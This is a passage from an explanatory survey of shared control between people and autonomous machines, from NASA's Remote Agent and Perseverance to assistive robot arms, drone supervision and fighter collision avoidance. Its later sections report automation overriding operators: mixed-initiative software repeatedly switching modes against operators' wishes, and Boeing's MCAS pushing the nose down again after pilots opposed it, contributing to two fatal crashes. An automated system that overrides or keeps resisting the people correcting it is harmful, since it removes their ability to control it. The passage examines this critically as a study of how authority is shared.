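| Level | People on Earth prepare | Onboard planner | Onboard executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands for immediate use | Not used | Not used |
| 2 | A sequence of commands | Not used | Runs the sequence |
| 3 | A complete plan | Not used | Carries out the plan |
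| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | Confirms it and passes it on | Carries out the plan |
| 5 | A plan with some goals not worked out | Completes the plan | Carries out the plan |
| 6 | Goals | Writes the plan | Carries out the plan |

The team planned to build confidence with a 12-hour run at level 3, then run for six days at level 6. In March 1999 the managers ruled that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off after each use, because doing so would affect the camera's temperature. They also limited engine thrust to about 12 hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team shortened the six days to two.

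The managers worried most about the planner because nobody could predict exactly what plan it would write. In the two-day version, a fault might force it to start a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds, too many to test. The team used its knowledge of the model to find 25 moments when the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests around them. It found two more bugs and calculated that the planner would fail to produce a plan in time from about 0.5% of starting points. This shortcut required a model that engineers could read, and learned systems don't normally have one.

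On 6 May, before the experiment began, another fault put the probe into its protective safe mode. Recovery took a week, and the managers reclaimed another to prepare for the asteroid. With only one week left, they agreed to skip the 12-hour run. Bernard and colleagues took this as a sign of confidence in the software, but skipping the run for lack of time also removed the first stage of a plan to grant autonomy gradually, and Remote Agent first flew at level 6.

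### The flight of May 1999

The first run began on Monday, 17 May. The team was soon alarmed to see the planner searching along a different path from the one it had followed in a supposedly identical test on Earth. The planner produced a correct plan, and the team later found that the files listing the asteroids differed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their unease resembled the objections of autonomy's critics.

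The team then fed Remote Agent false readings that showed the camera's switch stuck on. After repeatedly trying to turn the camera off, Remote Agent wrote a new plan that left it on. The team kept simulating the fault for the whole run, which also kept the software within the managers' rule about the camera.

At about seven on Tuesday morning, the controllers realized that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. The probe was in no danger. Telemetry showed that the program was still running and had not abandoned its plan, which ruled out several explanations. The controllers sent simple commands to Remote Agent's executive to collect more information, and then stopped the experiment.

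By late afternoon the team had found the cause in the executive, which ran several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. The programmers had failed to protect a piece of code that only one thread at a time should have been able to use. If two threads reached it in an unlucky order, each waited for a signal from the other, and the plan stopped. The bug had not appeared in about 3,000 earlier runs on Earth, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. If the flight had been just like those runs, a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 would have been unlikely. The timing of events may therefore have been different on the spacecraft than in the simulators, although the team may also have been unlucky.

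Overnight the team prepared and tested a six-hour run to cover what remained. It had also written a fix for the bug, but the managers refused to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. The known bug was unlikely to recur within six hours, and they preferred that risk to the risk that new code might contain an unknown bug.

The second run, on Friday, 21 May, included three more simulated faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had apparently stopped communicating. It recognized that a sensor had failed and that the device it monitored was working. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, it switched to a different set. A real problem also occurred when a message about the ion engine was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, leaving Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The error did no harm, but Bernard and colleagues had not found its cause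 when they wrote their report.

### Success or setback?

JPL announced in June 1999 that the experiment had met all its objectives in 29 hours of the first run and six of the second. This was accurate, but most of the objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as planning on board, rejecting an unachievable goal and replanning after a failure, so the first run met an estimated 70% of them even though it ended in a deadlock. The flight showed that software could do these things on a real spacecraft, but it was poor evidence of reliability because two software problems occurred in 35 hours.

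The press release also credited Remote Agent with providing all the clues to its own bug, but the technical reports describe engineers working out the cause from telemetry. Livingstone's model covered hardware such as switches, valves and sensors, so it probably could not have diagnosed a fault in the executive's code.

Ron Garret, who led the development of one of Remote Agent's components, calls the flight a technological success but "a political disaster" in the abstract of a 2012 talk at Google, *The Remote Agent Experiment*. He blames the flight for NASA not having flown an autonomous mission since. Just after the flight, Nayak and colleagues had believed that it had made NASA more willing to use highly autonomous systems on its missions.

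Garret knew the project from the inside, but his abstract doesn't show that the flight caused NASA's caution. Managers already had reasons to be cautious, and the software had cost $8 million to develop. His claim also concerns full control of an interplanetary spacecraft. NASA later used onboard planning and other autonomous software, usually with authority over a narrower set of decisions.

### Narrower grants of authority

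From 2003, a JPL group led by Steve Chien ran a planner on Earth Observing One, an Earth-imaging satellite. Other onboard software searched the images for events such as eruptions and floods. If it found one, the planner could replace a less important observation with another look at the event on a later pass. Scientists set the priorities. The planner, the executive and the satellite's original flight software each enforced safety rules, such as a limit on how long an instrument could stay on, so a mistake in one of them would not necessarily damage the satellite. Chien's group estimated that the software saved more than $1 million a year in operating costs, and it remained in use until the mission ended in 2017.

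On the Mars rover Curiosity, a program called AEGIS chooses rocks for an instrument that fires a laser at a target and analyses the light given off. After a drive, nobody on Earth has yet seen the rover's new surroundings in detail, so without AEGIS it would have to wait for scientists to study its pictures or fire at a spot they had chosen without seeing it. AEGIS finds rocks in the pictures, ranks them by criteria the scientists have set, and measures the best. It does not control where the rover drives, so a poor choice wastes little more than some time and a few laser shots. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS had picked the most desired kind of material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with the roughly 24% they expected without intelligent targeting.

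A driving mistake can do much more damage. In 2009 the rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil and never left. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, still has considerable freedom to steer itself. Its AutoNav software takes pictures as the rover drives and chooses a path around obstacles between waypoints, fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. AutoNav may choose routes only inside "keep-in zones", which NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows as boxes on a map of one drive. Vandi Verma and colleagues at JPL reported in 2023 that AutoNav had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that Perseverance covered in its first Martian year. By August 2026 the rover was making almost all its drives without direct human intervention, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026).

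Perseverance has also had a planner on board since 5 October 2023. Until then, people on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance. If they allowed 90 minutes for a drive and it took 60, the rover could spend half an hour idle. The On Board Planner adjusts the schedule based on how long each activity actually takes and current conditions on Mars, so the rover can start the next activity early. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that it has reduced idle time significantly. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* (2026).

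The ground team still supplies the activities and their constraints. The planner mainly controls their timing, whereas Remote Agent could work out which tasks a goal required. This narrower role makes the planner's behaviour easier to check in advance, and the rover can still recover much of the time that a fixed schedule wastes.

### The drives of December 2025

AutoNav can't see far ahead, so Perseverance's drivers on Earth normally set the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 and 246 metres following waypoints from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

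JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed pictures from orbit and slope measurements, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. It then reviewed and revised the route and wrote the commands in the rover's specialized language. The engineers tested the commands on a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

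JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can describe only Claude's first version. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital pictures Claude had used, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. NASA's map of the second drive also shows that the drivers set the first stretch themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

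Claude therefore had the initiative in proposing a route, while people kept the authority to change it and decide whether to send it. AutoNav, a much older technology, had more authority during the same drives because it could choose a path within its zones without anyone's approval. It had to act on Mars, where it could not wait for an answer, whereas Claude's work was done on Earth, where engineers could check it.

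The engineers estimated that this method would halve the time needed to plan a route, according to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Two successful drives can't show how often Claude would propose a dangerous route or how often reviewers would miss one. They also can't show how much time the method would save if engineers had to review every route thoroughly. In August 2026, Loupia described NASA as still testing its AI tool for preparing routes.

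## How do a person and a robot share control of one task?

The communication delay between Earth and Mars forces Perseverance's drivers to do most of their work before the rover moves. When a robot is close enough to control in real time, an operator can also step in while it works. The operator and robot can take turns, which requires a rule for transferring control. They can also steer at the same time, a form of shared control in which software blends their commands into a single movement. The software then needs a rule for how much weight to give each command.

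### Taking turns in robot assembly

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied turn-taking, which they called sliding autonomy, with three robots that built structures together. The long-term aim was to assemble things like solar power arrays in orbit. *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004) describes early experiments in which the robots docked both ends of a suspended beam and an operator could help when they got stuck. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues gave the robots a harder job, joining four beams and four connectors into a square. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a mobile arm pushed the beam into it.

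In most tasks, the person and the robots could divide acting and monitoring between them. The arm was good at docking a beam, but the final gap was about as small as the error in the camera measurements, so the robots sometimes couldn't determine whether they had finished. The operator could judge this from the video while the arm did the docking. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the operator could take over the acting and the software the monitoring. The operator knew better where to point the camera, but only the software could confirm that it had detected the marker.

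One person can't watch three robots closely, so the robots had to know when to call her. Before each attempt at a task, the software compared the expected time to finish if the robot tried next with the expected time if the operator did. For the robot, the estimate was:

E = p × S + (1 − p) × (F + N)

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, S is the average time of a successful attempt, and F is the average time of a failed one. N is the expected time to finish after a failure, assuming whichever side is then quicker makes the next attempt. The estimate for the operator has the same form.

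Suppose a robot docks a beam on its first attempt 80% of the time, in 40 seconds, and a failed attempt takes 90 seconds. The operator always succeeds but needs 70 seconds. If the robot tries first and she takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (90 + 70) = 64 seconds. That is less than 70, so the robot should try. If it fails, its chance of success might drop to 40%, because whatever jammed the beam is probably still there. The expected time from that point would be 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × (90 + 70) = 112 seconds if the robot tried again, compared with 70 if she took over immediately, so the robot should call her.

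The software based its estimates on earlier attempts and kept separate records for each operator. It used a novice's learning curve to predict how long her next attempt would take, until her performance levelled off, usually after 15 to 20 attempts at a task. Because people rarely gave control back on their own, the software also counted an attempt as a failure if it ran well past the usual time, and could then prompt them to return the task.

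Sellner and colleagues describe several flaws in this rule. If an operator tried to return a task that the software had calculated she would do better, the software would repeat the calculation and probably hand the task back to her. The software also didn't track whether she was busy, so it could request her help with several tasks at once and leave the robots waiting.

### What the assembly experiments found

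The researchers compared full autonomy, full remote control and two forms of sliding autonomy. One form let the operator help only when the robots asked, while the other also let her step in whenever she wanted. Two members of the project made 48 runs each, building one side of the square per run, and the robots made another 24 runs alone. The researchers had hoped to recruit outsiders, but after 14 hours of training, novices were still three times slower than experts.

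Successful runs averaged 437 to 492 seconds in the modes that involved autonomy and 729 to 911 seconds under remote control. The robots succeeded in 75% of runs on their own, and the operators succeeded in 96% by remote control. Sliding autonomy's success rate was generally between the two, and the operators rated its workload at about half that of remote control. But one operator did no better than the robots alone when she had to wait for them to ask for help, which they can do only for failures they detect.

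These results come from few runs, with six failures in 24 autonomous runs and one in 24 remote-controlled runs. If the two modes were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The two forms of sliding autonomy also differed in more than the freedom to interrupt, because an operator who could only wait for requests had her screen off and another task to do, while one who could step in watched the whole time. Any improvement in success may have come from watching instead.

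The average times also leave out failed runs. If a failed attempt took as long as a successful one and the robots could repeat it, full autonomy would take about 580 seconds per completed side, which is still less time than remote control takes. Human help is therefore most valuable when a failure is hard to undo, such as when a dropped beam would drift away in orbit.

Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, report the same pattern, with speed close to full autonomy and reliability close to remote control. They worked on the same project, so this is not independent confirmation.

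Each transfer of control also creates a chance of error. Jiang and Arkin compare it to handing off hospital patients between staff, where a miscommunication once led to the wrong leg being amputated. In the assembly team, the other robots watched for the operator to finish the task she had taken over and then carried on. If she undid earlier work or did a later step first, the team lost its coordination.

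An operator who has been busy elsewhere must also find out what went wrong before she can help. Sellner and colleagues had 32 people play a video game between trials. In each trial, participants watched a replay of a docking attempt and had to identify why the robot had asked for help. They were fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of video from the main camera and a schematic view of the beam and connector. A 20-second replay made them more accurate but slower, partly because they couldn't answer until it ended.

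### How many robots can one person run?

The time an operator spends on one robot limits how many others she can look after. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend to restore acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. Unlike a numbered level of autonomy, neglect time is something an observer can time with a stopwatch, but it depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. A robot that can cross an empty hall alone for ten minutes may need help every minute in a cluttered one.

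The number of robots one person can operate at once is called the fan-out:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

With 60 seconds of neglect time and 20 seconds of interaction time, fan-out is (60 + 20) / 20 = 4 robots. The operator spends 20 seconds on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood also work backward, calculating interaction effort from measured fan-out and the time a robot stays active. This is useful because an operator may be thinking about a robot without touching its controls.

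One person can usually run fewer robots than the formula predicts, because it leaves out the time she needs to work out what is happening when she turns to another robot. If this takes 10 seconds in the example, each robot occupies her for 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to (60 + 30) / 30 = 3.

Even without those extra 10 seconds, four robots would need 80 seconds of attention in every 80-second cycle, so the operator would have no slack to recover from a delay. Robots also don't need attention at regular intervals. If neglect and interaction times varied randomly around their averages, following exponential distributions, a standard queueing formula shows that each robot would wait an average of about 21 seconds whenever it needed her. She would still have nothing to do about a fifth of the time, because sometimes several robots would need her at once and at other times none would.

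In the course slides *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) list three things a vehicle may wait for the operator to do: solve the problem, finish with other vehicles, or notice and understand a new situation. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included waits when calculating how many simulated unmanned aircraft one operator could control. The predicted number fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. An estimate of four aircraft would drop to 1.3 with the 67% cut and 2.6 with the 36% cut.

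False alarms further reduce the number of robots one operator can handle. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual model ignores them and assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next as the robots' performance requires. The formula also treats the robots as independent, but in the assembly team, the arm couldn't insert a beam until the crane had braced the connector, so one robot waiting for help could stop the others.

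### Blending two commands

Turn-taking is awkward for someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick, because she may want help with aiming while she is still choosing where to go. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, described a general way to combine the two commands:

executed command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

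The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. The software predicts the person's goal by comparing her movement so far with efficient routes to the objects she might want. It can increase α as its confidence in one goal rises. Droge and Egerstedt describe two other ways to set such a weight. The operator can set it, which requires her to keep track of the task's difficulty and the robot's abilities. Alternatively, the weight can depend on a measure of threat, with greater danger giving the automation more control.

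Blending can work against the user if the software predicts the wrong goal. Suppose a mug is to the left of the arm and a glass is to the right. The user wants the mug and pushes the joystick fully left, which commands 10 centimetres per second. The software estimates a 0.9 probability that she wants the glass and commands the same speed to the right. If α, the weight on the software's command, is 0.8, the arm moves away from the mug at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 centimetres per second.

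Her resistance is evidence that the prediction is wrong. Suppose the software updates its estimate every half second, and that she is three times as likely to push left if she wants the mug as if she wants the other object. Let α be 0 when the two objects are equally probable and rise linearly to 1 when the software is certain.

| Time | Probability of glass | α | Robot's command | Arm's speed | Arm's position at the end |
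|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 s | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10 cm/s right | 6 cm/s right | 3 cm right |
| 0.5–1 s | 0.75 | 0.5 | 10 cm/s right | 0 | 3 cm right |
| 1–1.5 s | 0.50 | 0 | No effect | 10 cm/s left | 2 cm left |
| 1.5–2 s | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 cm/s left | 10 cm/s left | 7 cm left |

After two seconds the arm is 7 centimetres to the left, but without help it would be 20 centimetres to the left. If α had stayed at 0.8 and the software had never revised its prediction, the arm would be 12 centimetres to the right.

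This recovery depends on the software inferring the person's goal from the joystick. If it used the arm's movement instead, it would count the first three centimetres to the right as further evidence that the person wanted the glass, even though its own command had caused that movement.

Averaging can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If a post is straight ahead, the person may steer left around it while the robot steers right. With equal weights, the sideways movements cancel and the arm hits the post.

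Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggested that no single rule for α suits every case. They concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident about the person's goal may give little help, because the goal may not be clear until she has almost reached it. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Shervin Javdani, Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell (2015) let the robot help while it is still uncertain. They model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, which resembles the model Friday used to reschedule meetings, except that part of the state is hidden. The hidden part is the person's goal, and her commands provide evidence about it.

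An exact solution would take too much computation, so the researchers use an approximation. For each possible goal, the software calculates how much work would remain after each movement the robot could make. For each movement, it averages these amounts across the goals, weighted by each goal's current probability, and it picks the movement with the lowest average. This calculation treats the user's goal as if it would become known after the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

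Suppose the mug and the glass are both 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, the mug 15 centimetres to one side and the glass 15 to the other. If they are equally likely to be the target, a robot that follows the confidence rule above does nothing. But moving 10 centimetres straight ahead brings the hand about 9.2 centimetres closer to both. Moving the same distance towards the mug brings it 10 centimetres closer to the mug but only 6.9 closer to the glass, an average of about 8.5. The robot should therefore go straight ahead. If the probability of the mug rises to 0.9, heading for the mug is better because it brings the hand 9.7 centimetres closer to the target on average.

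The software still needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. Siddharth Reddy, Dragan and Sergey Levine removed both requirements in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their software learns by trial and error from a reward for completing the task. Given the situation and the user's command, it estimates the value of every available action, discards those whose values are too low, and carries out the remaining action closest to the command.

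Suppose four actions have values of 10, 8, 2 and 0, and the software keeps those worth at least 70% of the best, which leaves the first two. If the user chose the action worth 8, the software carries it out, even though it rates another action higher. If she chose the one worth 2, the software replaces it with whichever of the first two is more similar to it. Raising the cutoff to 100% would leave only the best action and give the machine full control, while lowering it to zero would let every command through. Averaging two actions could steer the robot into the post, and the software avoids this by picking one.

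Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people landing a spacecraft in a video game and four people flying a real quadcopter. The software could help without being told the user's target, because the user's commands gave clues to it. The researchers called the work a proof of concept. During training, the software needs a reward that reflects what the user wanted, which is easy to provide in a landing game but harder when someone is cooking or getting dressed.

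### Faster work and a weaker sense of control

In a user study by Javdani and colleagues, people picked up objects with a robot arm faster and with less joystick input when using the team's method than when using a blending method that first predicted the goal. But their ratings of the two systems were mixed, and they described a trade-off between staying in control and finishing quickly.

Maggie Collier, Rithika Narayan and Henny Admoni (2025) measured this trade-off more directly in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Sense of agency is cognitive science's term for the experience of controlling what happens around you. As the robot took more control, people performed the task better but felt less agency.

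*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Behal and colleagues, 2012) found the same conflict among people with spinal cord injuries, who might rely on such a robot every day. Using an assistive arm took less effort in autonomous mode, but people who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied.

A designer who measures only speed and success would miss this drawback. But these were short studies, and people may feel differently after using an arm for months. Someone who enjoys controlling an arm for an hour in a laboratory may be glad to leave the work to it at the third meal of the day. The wrong-goal example suggests that agency may depend on more than the size of α. The user would barely notice a high α when she and the robot both push towards the mug, but it takes the arm out of her control when they disagree.

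### Learned policies and language models

Recent robots often act on a learned policy, a model trained to choose movements from camera images and other inputs. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu and colleagues trained such policies by turn-taking. An operator took over when the robot was going wrong, and the software learned from her corrections and the robot's own attempts. After one to two and a half hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks that included precise assembly. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, however, an intervention improved the software's estimate of who should do a task but didn't make the robot better at it.

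Models trained on images and text can also help infer goals. *Casper*, by Huihan Liu, Rutav Shah and colleagues (2025), uses one to interpret short stretches of remote control. If an operator drives a robot towards a shelf, for example, the model can use general knowledge about the objects there to infer what she probably intends. The robot can then carry out the rest using skills from a library. Once a skill starts, the robot steers, so Casper is closer to turn-taking than to blending. In user studies, Casper improved performance, reduced mental effort and increased satisfaction compared with direct control and earlier forms of assistance. The higher satisfaction doesn't show that people also felt more in control.

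In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of people interacting with robots that use language models. They found that the research was largely exploratory. The studies gave robots widely varying degrees of autonomy and measured results in many different ways. This makes it hard to tell which way of sharing control works best.

A language model lets a user say which object she wants, and this could prevent the confusion between the mug and the glass. She may still want a joystick for things that are hard to describe, such as exactly how close to her mouth a fork should stop.

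## Who may change the level of autonomy, and may the machine refuse?

In an adaptable system, the user changes the level of autonomy, as when someone using a robotic arm takes back the joystick to place a fork exactly. An adaptive system makes the change itself, and some systems let either the user or the machine do it.

Adaptable automation is predictable because the level stays where the person set it. But people need help most when they are busiest, and then they have the least attention to spare for changing a setting. Adaptive automation changes the level for them, but it may do so when they don't expect or want it.

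### What should trigger a change?

*Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) reviews several triggers for changing the level of autonomy. In one flight simulator, software moved tasks between itself and the pilot based on the pilot's performance, which worked better than a fixed division. Another system estimated workload from electrical activity in the brain and reduced both errors and perceived workload. Kaber and Endsley changed levels on a preset schedule, and people still had a lower workload and did better on a secondary task.

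The result with the schedule suggests that change itself may help, perhaps by keeping people alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, changing the level of automation with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the first group had more changes of level. This means that an adaptive system can beat a fixed one without detecting when anyone needs help, though it doesn't prove that the two triggers are equally good.

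*Teaming with Technology*, which compares results across studies, is more favourable to adaptive automation, finding that it reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. It also warns that performance-based switching can erode trust if people can't see the reason for the switch or it comes at a bad time.

In studies that compare these arrangements, giving the person a say seems to help. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) states that in driving, adaptable automation performs better than fully adaptive automation and that drivers accept it more readily. Ramesh and colleagues cite studies, including one on remote control in space, in which people did better when both they and the machine could change the level of autonomy. But the baseline in these comparisons is a machine that can already change the level, so they don't show what that ability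 adds when the person can already change it.

### Operator and software fighting over the mode

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, studied a robot with two modes. In one, an operator drove it with a joypad, and in the other, the operator clicked on a map and the robot drove itself to that point. A program compared the robot's progress towards its goal with that of an ideal driver. If the robot fell far enough behind in either mode, the program switched to the other. It did not switch while the robot was reversing, because reversing was probably an attempt to get out of a corner.

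The first experiment used a simulated robot. In one part of the course, noise in the laser sensor disrupted the robot's own navigation. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was moving. The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, where operators searched offices for stuffed animals that represented disaster victims, with a meerkat for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one.

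| Experiment | Who could switch | Average time | Switches per run | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator | 418 s | 10.4 | 44 |
| | Software | 392 s | 3.1 | 29 |
| | Either | 374 s | 13.6 (1.3 by software) | 33 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (joypad only) | 366 s | – | 39 |
| | Operator | 328 s | 9.1 | 26 |
| | Either | 350 s | 15.1 (3.4 by software) | 30 |

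The simulation seems to favour letting either side switch, but the operator-only runs came from a study of the same 16 people seven months earlier, so practice may explain why they were faster the second time. The comparison between "software" and "either" is fairer because the researchers varied the order of those two conditions. It suggests that operators benefited somewhat from being able to switch too, though they found the task slightly harder when they had to think about switching.

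With the real robot, operators who had sole control of the mode were significantly faster than those with only a joypad. When the software could also switch modes, the average time was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict for control. For instance, an operator might drive up to a hazard sign to read it while the software's goal was still the middle of the room. The software would detect a lack of progress and switch to autonomous driving, and the operator would switch back. Letting the software switch modes added 6.0 switches to a run, close to the 6.8 expected if operators had reversed every one of the software's 3.4 switches.

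Runs in which the software switched modes more often also took longer. This could mean that the conflicts slowed people down, or that weaker drivers triggered more interventions. Participants said they felt restricted and sometimes found the software intrusive, which supports the first explanation. Some thought it was redundant because they could easily switch modes themselves.

Later versions tried to give the software more information about the situation. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) added information about the operator's state. Ramesh and colleagues instead had the software look ahead and choose the mode that should suit the next stretch of ground. Their 14 participants with usable data had fewer conflicts and preferred the experience, but did not finish significantly faster. The researchers had labelled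 each part of the course by hand with its expected difficulties, so some of the improvement may have come from information the older program lacked.

Ramesh and colleagues told their participants that neither they nor the AI had ultimate authority over the mode. In practice, each switch stands until the other party reverses it. Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the two negotiate, so that an operator could refuse a handover in the middle of a manoeuvre and the software could insist in a critical situation. But negotiation takes time, and someone still has to decide what happens if it fails.

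### Delegating with a playbook

A person can avoid some of these conflicts by stating more clearly what she wants before the machine starts. In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed delegation interfaces modelled on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who know what it involves, work out the details themselves.

Someone in charge of four drones might call the play "search the valley". The software interprets this as flying there, dividing up the area, searching it and coming home. She can leave all the details to the software if she is in a hurry, or choose the drones, fix the altitude and forbid flights over a village if she has more time or stronger views. The software plans whatever she has left open, and can alert her if no plan meets her conditions.

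The level of autonomy therefore depends on how much she specifies, and it can differ between parts of the same job. She might dictate the route in detail and leave the search pattern open. Miller and Parasuraman saw a trade-off, because specifying more takes more work but makes the result easier to predict. MAPGEN's operators faced much the same choice when deciding whether to use "plan all" or add a few observations at a time.

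Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a research company, likewise compared delegation to a supervisor giving work to a subordinate, with the user controlling any change in the automation. It noted that few experiments had yet studied people supervising several unmanned vehicles this way. For a playbook to work, someone must also have written a suitable play, which is harder for a rescue in a collapsed building than for a routine patrol.

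A person can also set standing rules about what the machine may do without asking. Friday's users, for example, forbade it to move meetings into their lunch hour. For military aircraft, researchers developed Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which lets a pilot authorize different degrees of help for different tasks. She might let the aircraft manage its fuel alone but require it to ask before changing course. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib build a mathematical model on this idea and argue that the effectiveness of such systems depends on how and when the operator steps in.

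### A fighter that takes over from its pilot

The case for letting a machine override a person is strongest when she is unable to exercise her authority, a situation that playbooks and standing rules don't allow for. A fighter pilot in a steep turn, for example, can lose consciousness as blood drains from her head, and in a dive there is no time to wait some minutes for an answer, as Friday does.

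The US Air Force first tried warning pilots when they were about to hit the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 fighter had six such warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the alarms, and conscious pilots often found that the alarms came too early, so they ignored them or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, flies the escape maneuver itself. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) describes how it then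 returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, says that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Because it waits so long, a conscious pilot who intends to pull up will normally have done so already, and the system rarely interferes with ordinary flying.

Its designers initially let the pilot override it at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, the test team changed its mind because pushing the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds during an automatic pull-up could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during the manoeuvre. The pilot could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, and could cancel the whole manoeuvre with a paddle switch at the base of the control stick. The design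 therefore partly blocks reflexive inputs but always lets the pilot cancel deliberately.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. Counts like this depend on a judgment that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, but in one case there is little doubt. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a student who passed out after a turn of up to 8.4 times the force of gravity. His aircraft went into a steep, uncontrolled descent, and the system recovered it.

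### An airliner that resisted its crew

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a machine overrides people who are right. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with switches on his control wheel. Each time he let them go, MCAS could start again five seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

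The crew could have cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, but first they had to recognize what was wrong. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surfaces by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died in the crash.

Auto-GCAS and MCAS both activated without the pilot's approval, and pilots could disable either one. Auto-GCAS performs one short manoeuvre, which pilots know about and can cancel with a single switch under their hand. MCAS acted on one faulty reading and kept reactivating after the captain opposed it. His opposition was good evidence that something was wrong, but MCAS had no way to use it.

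### The off-switch game

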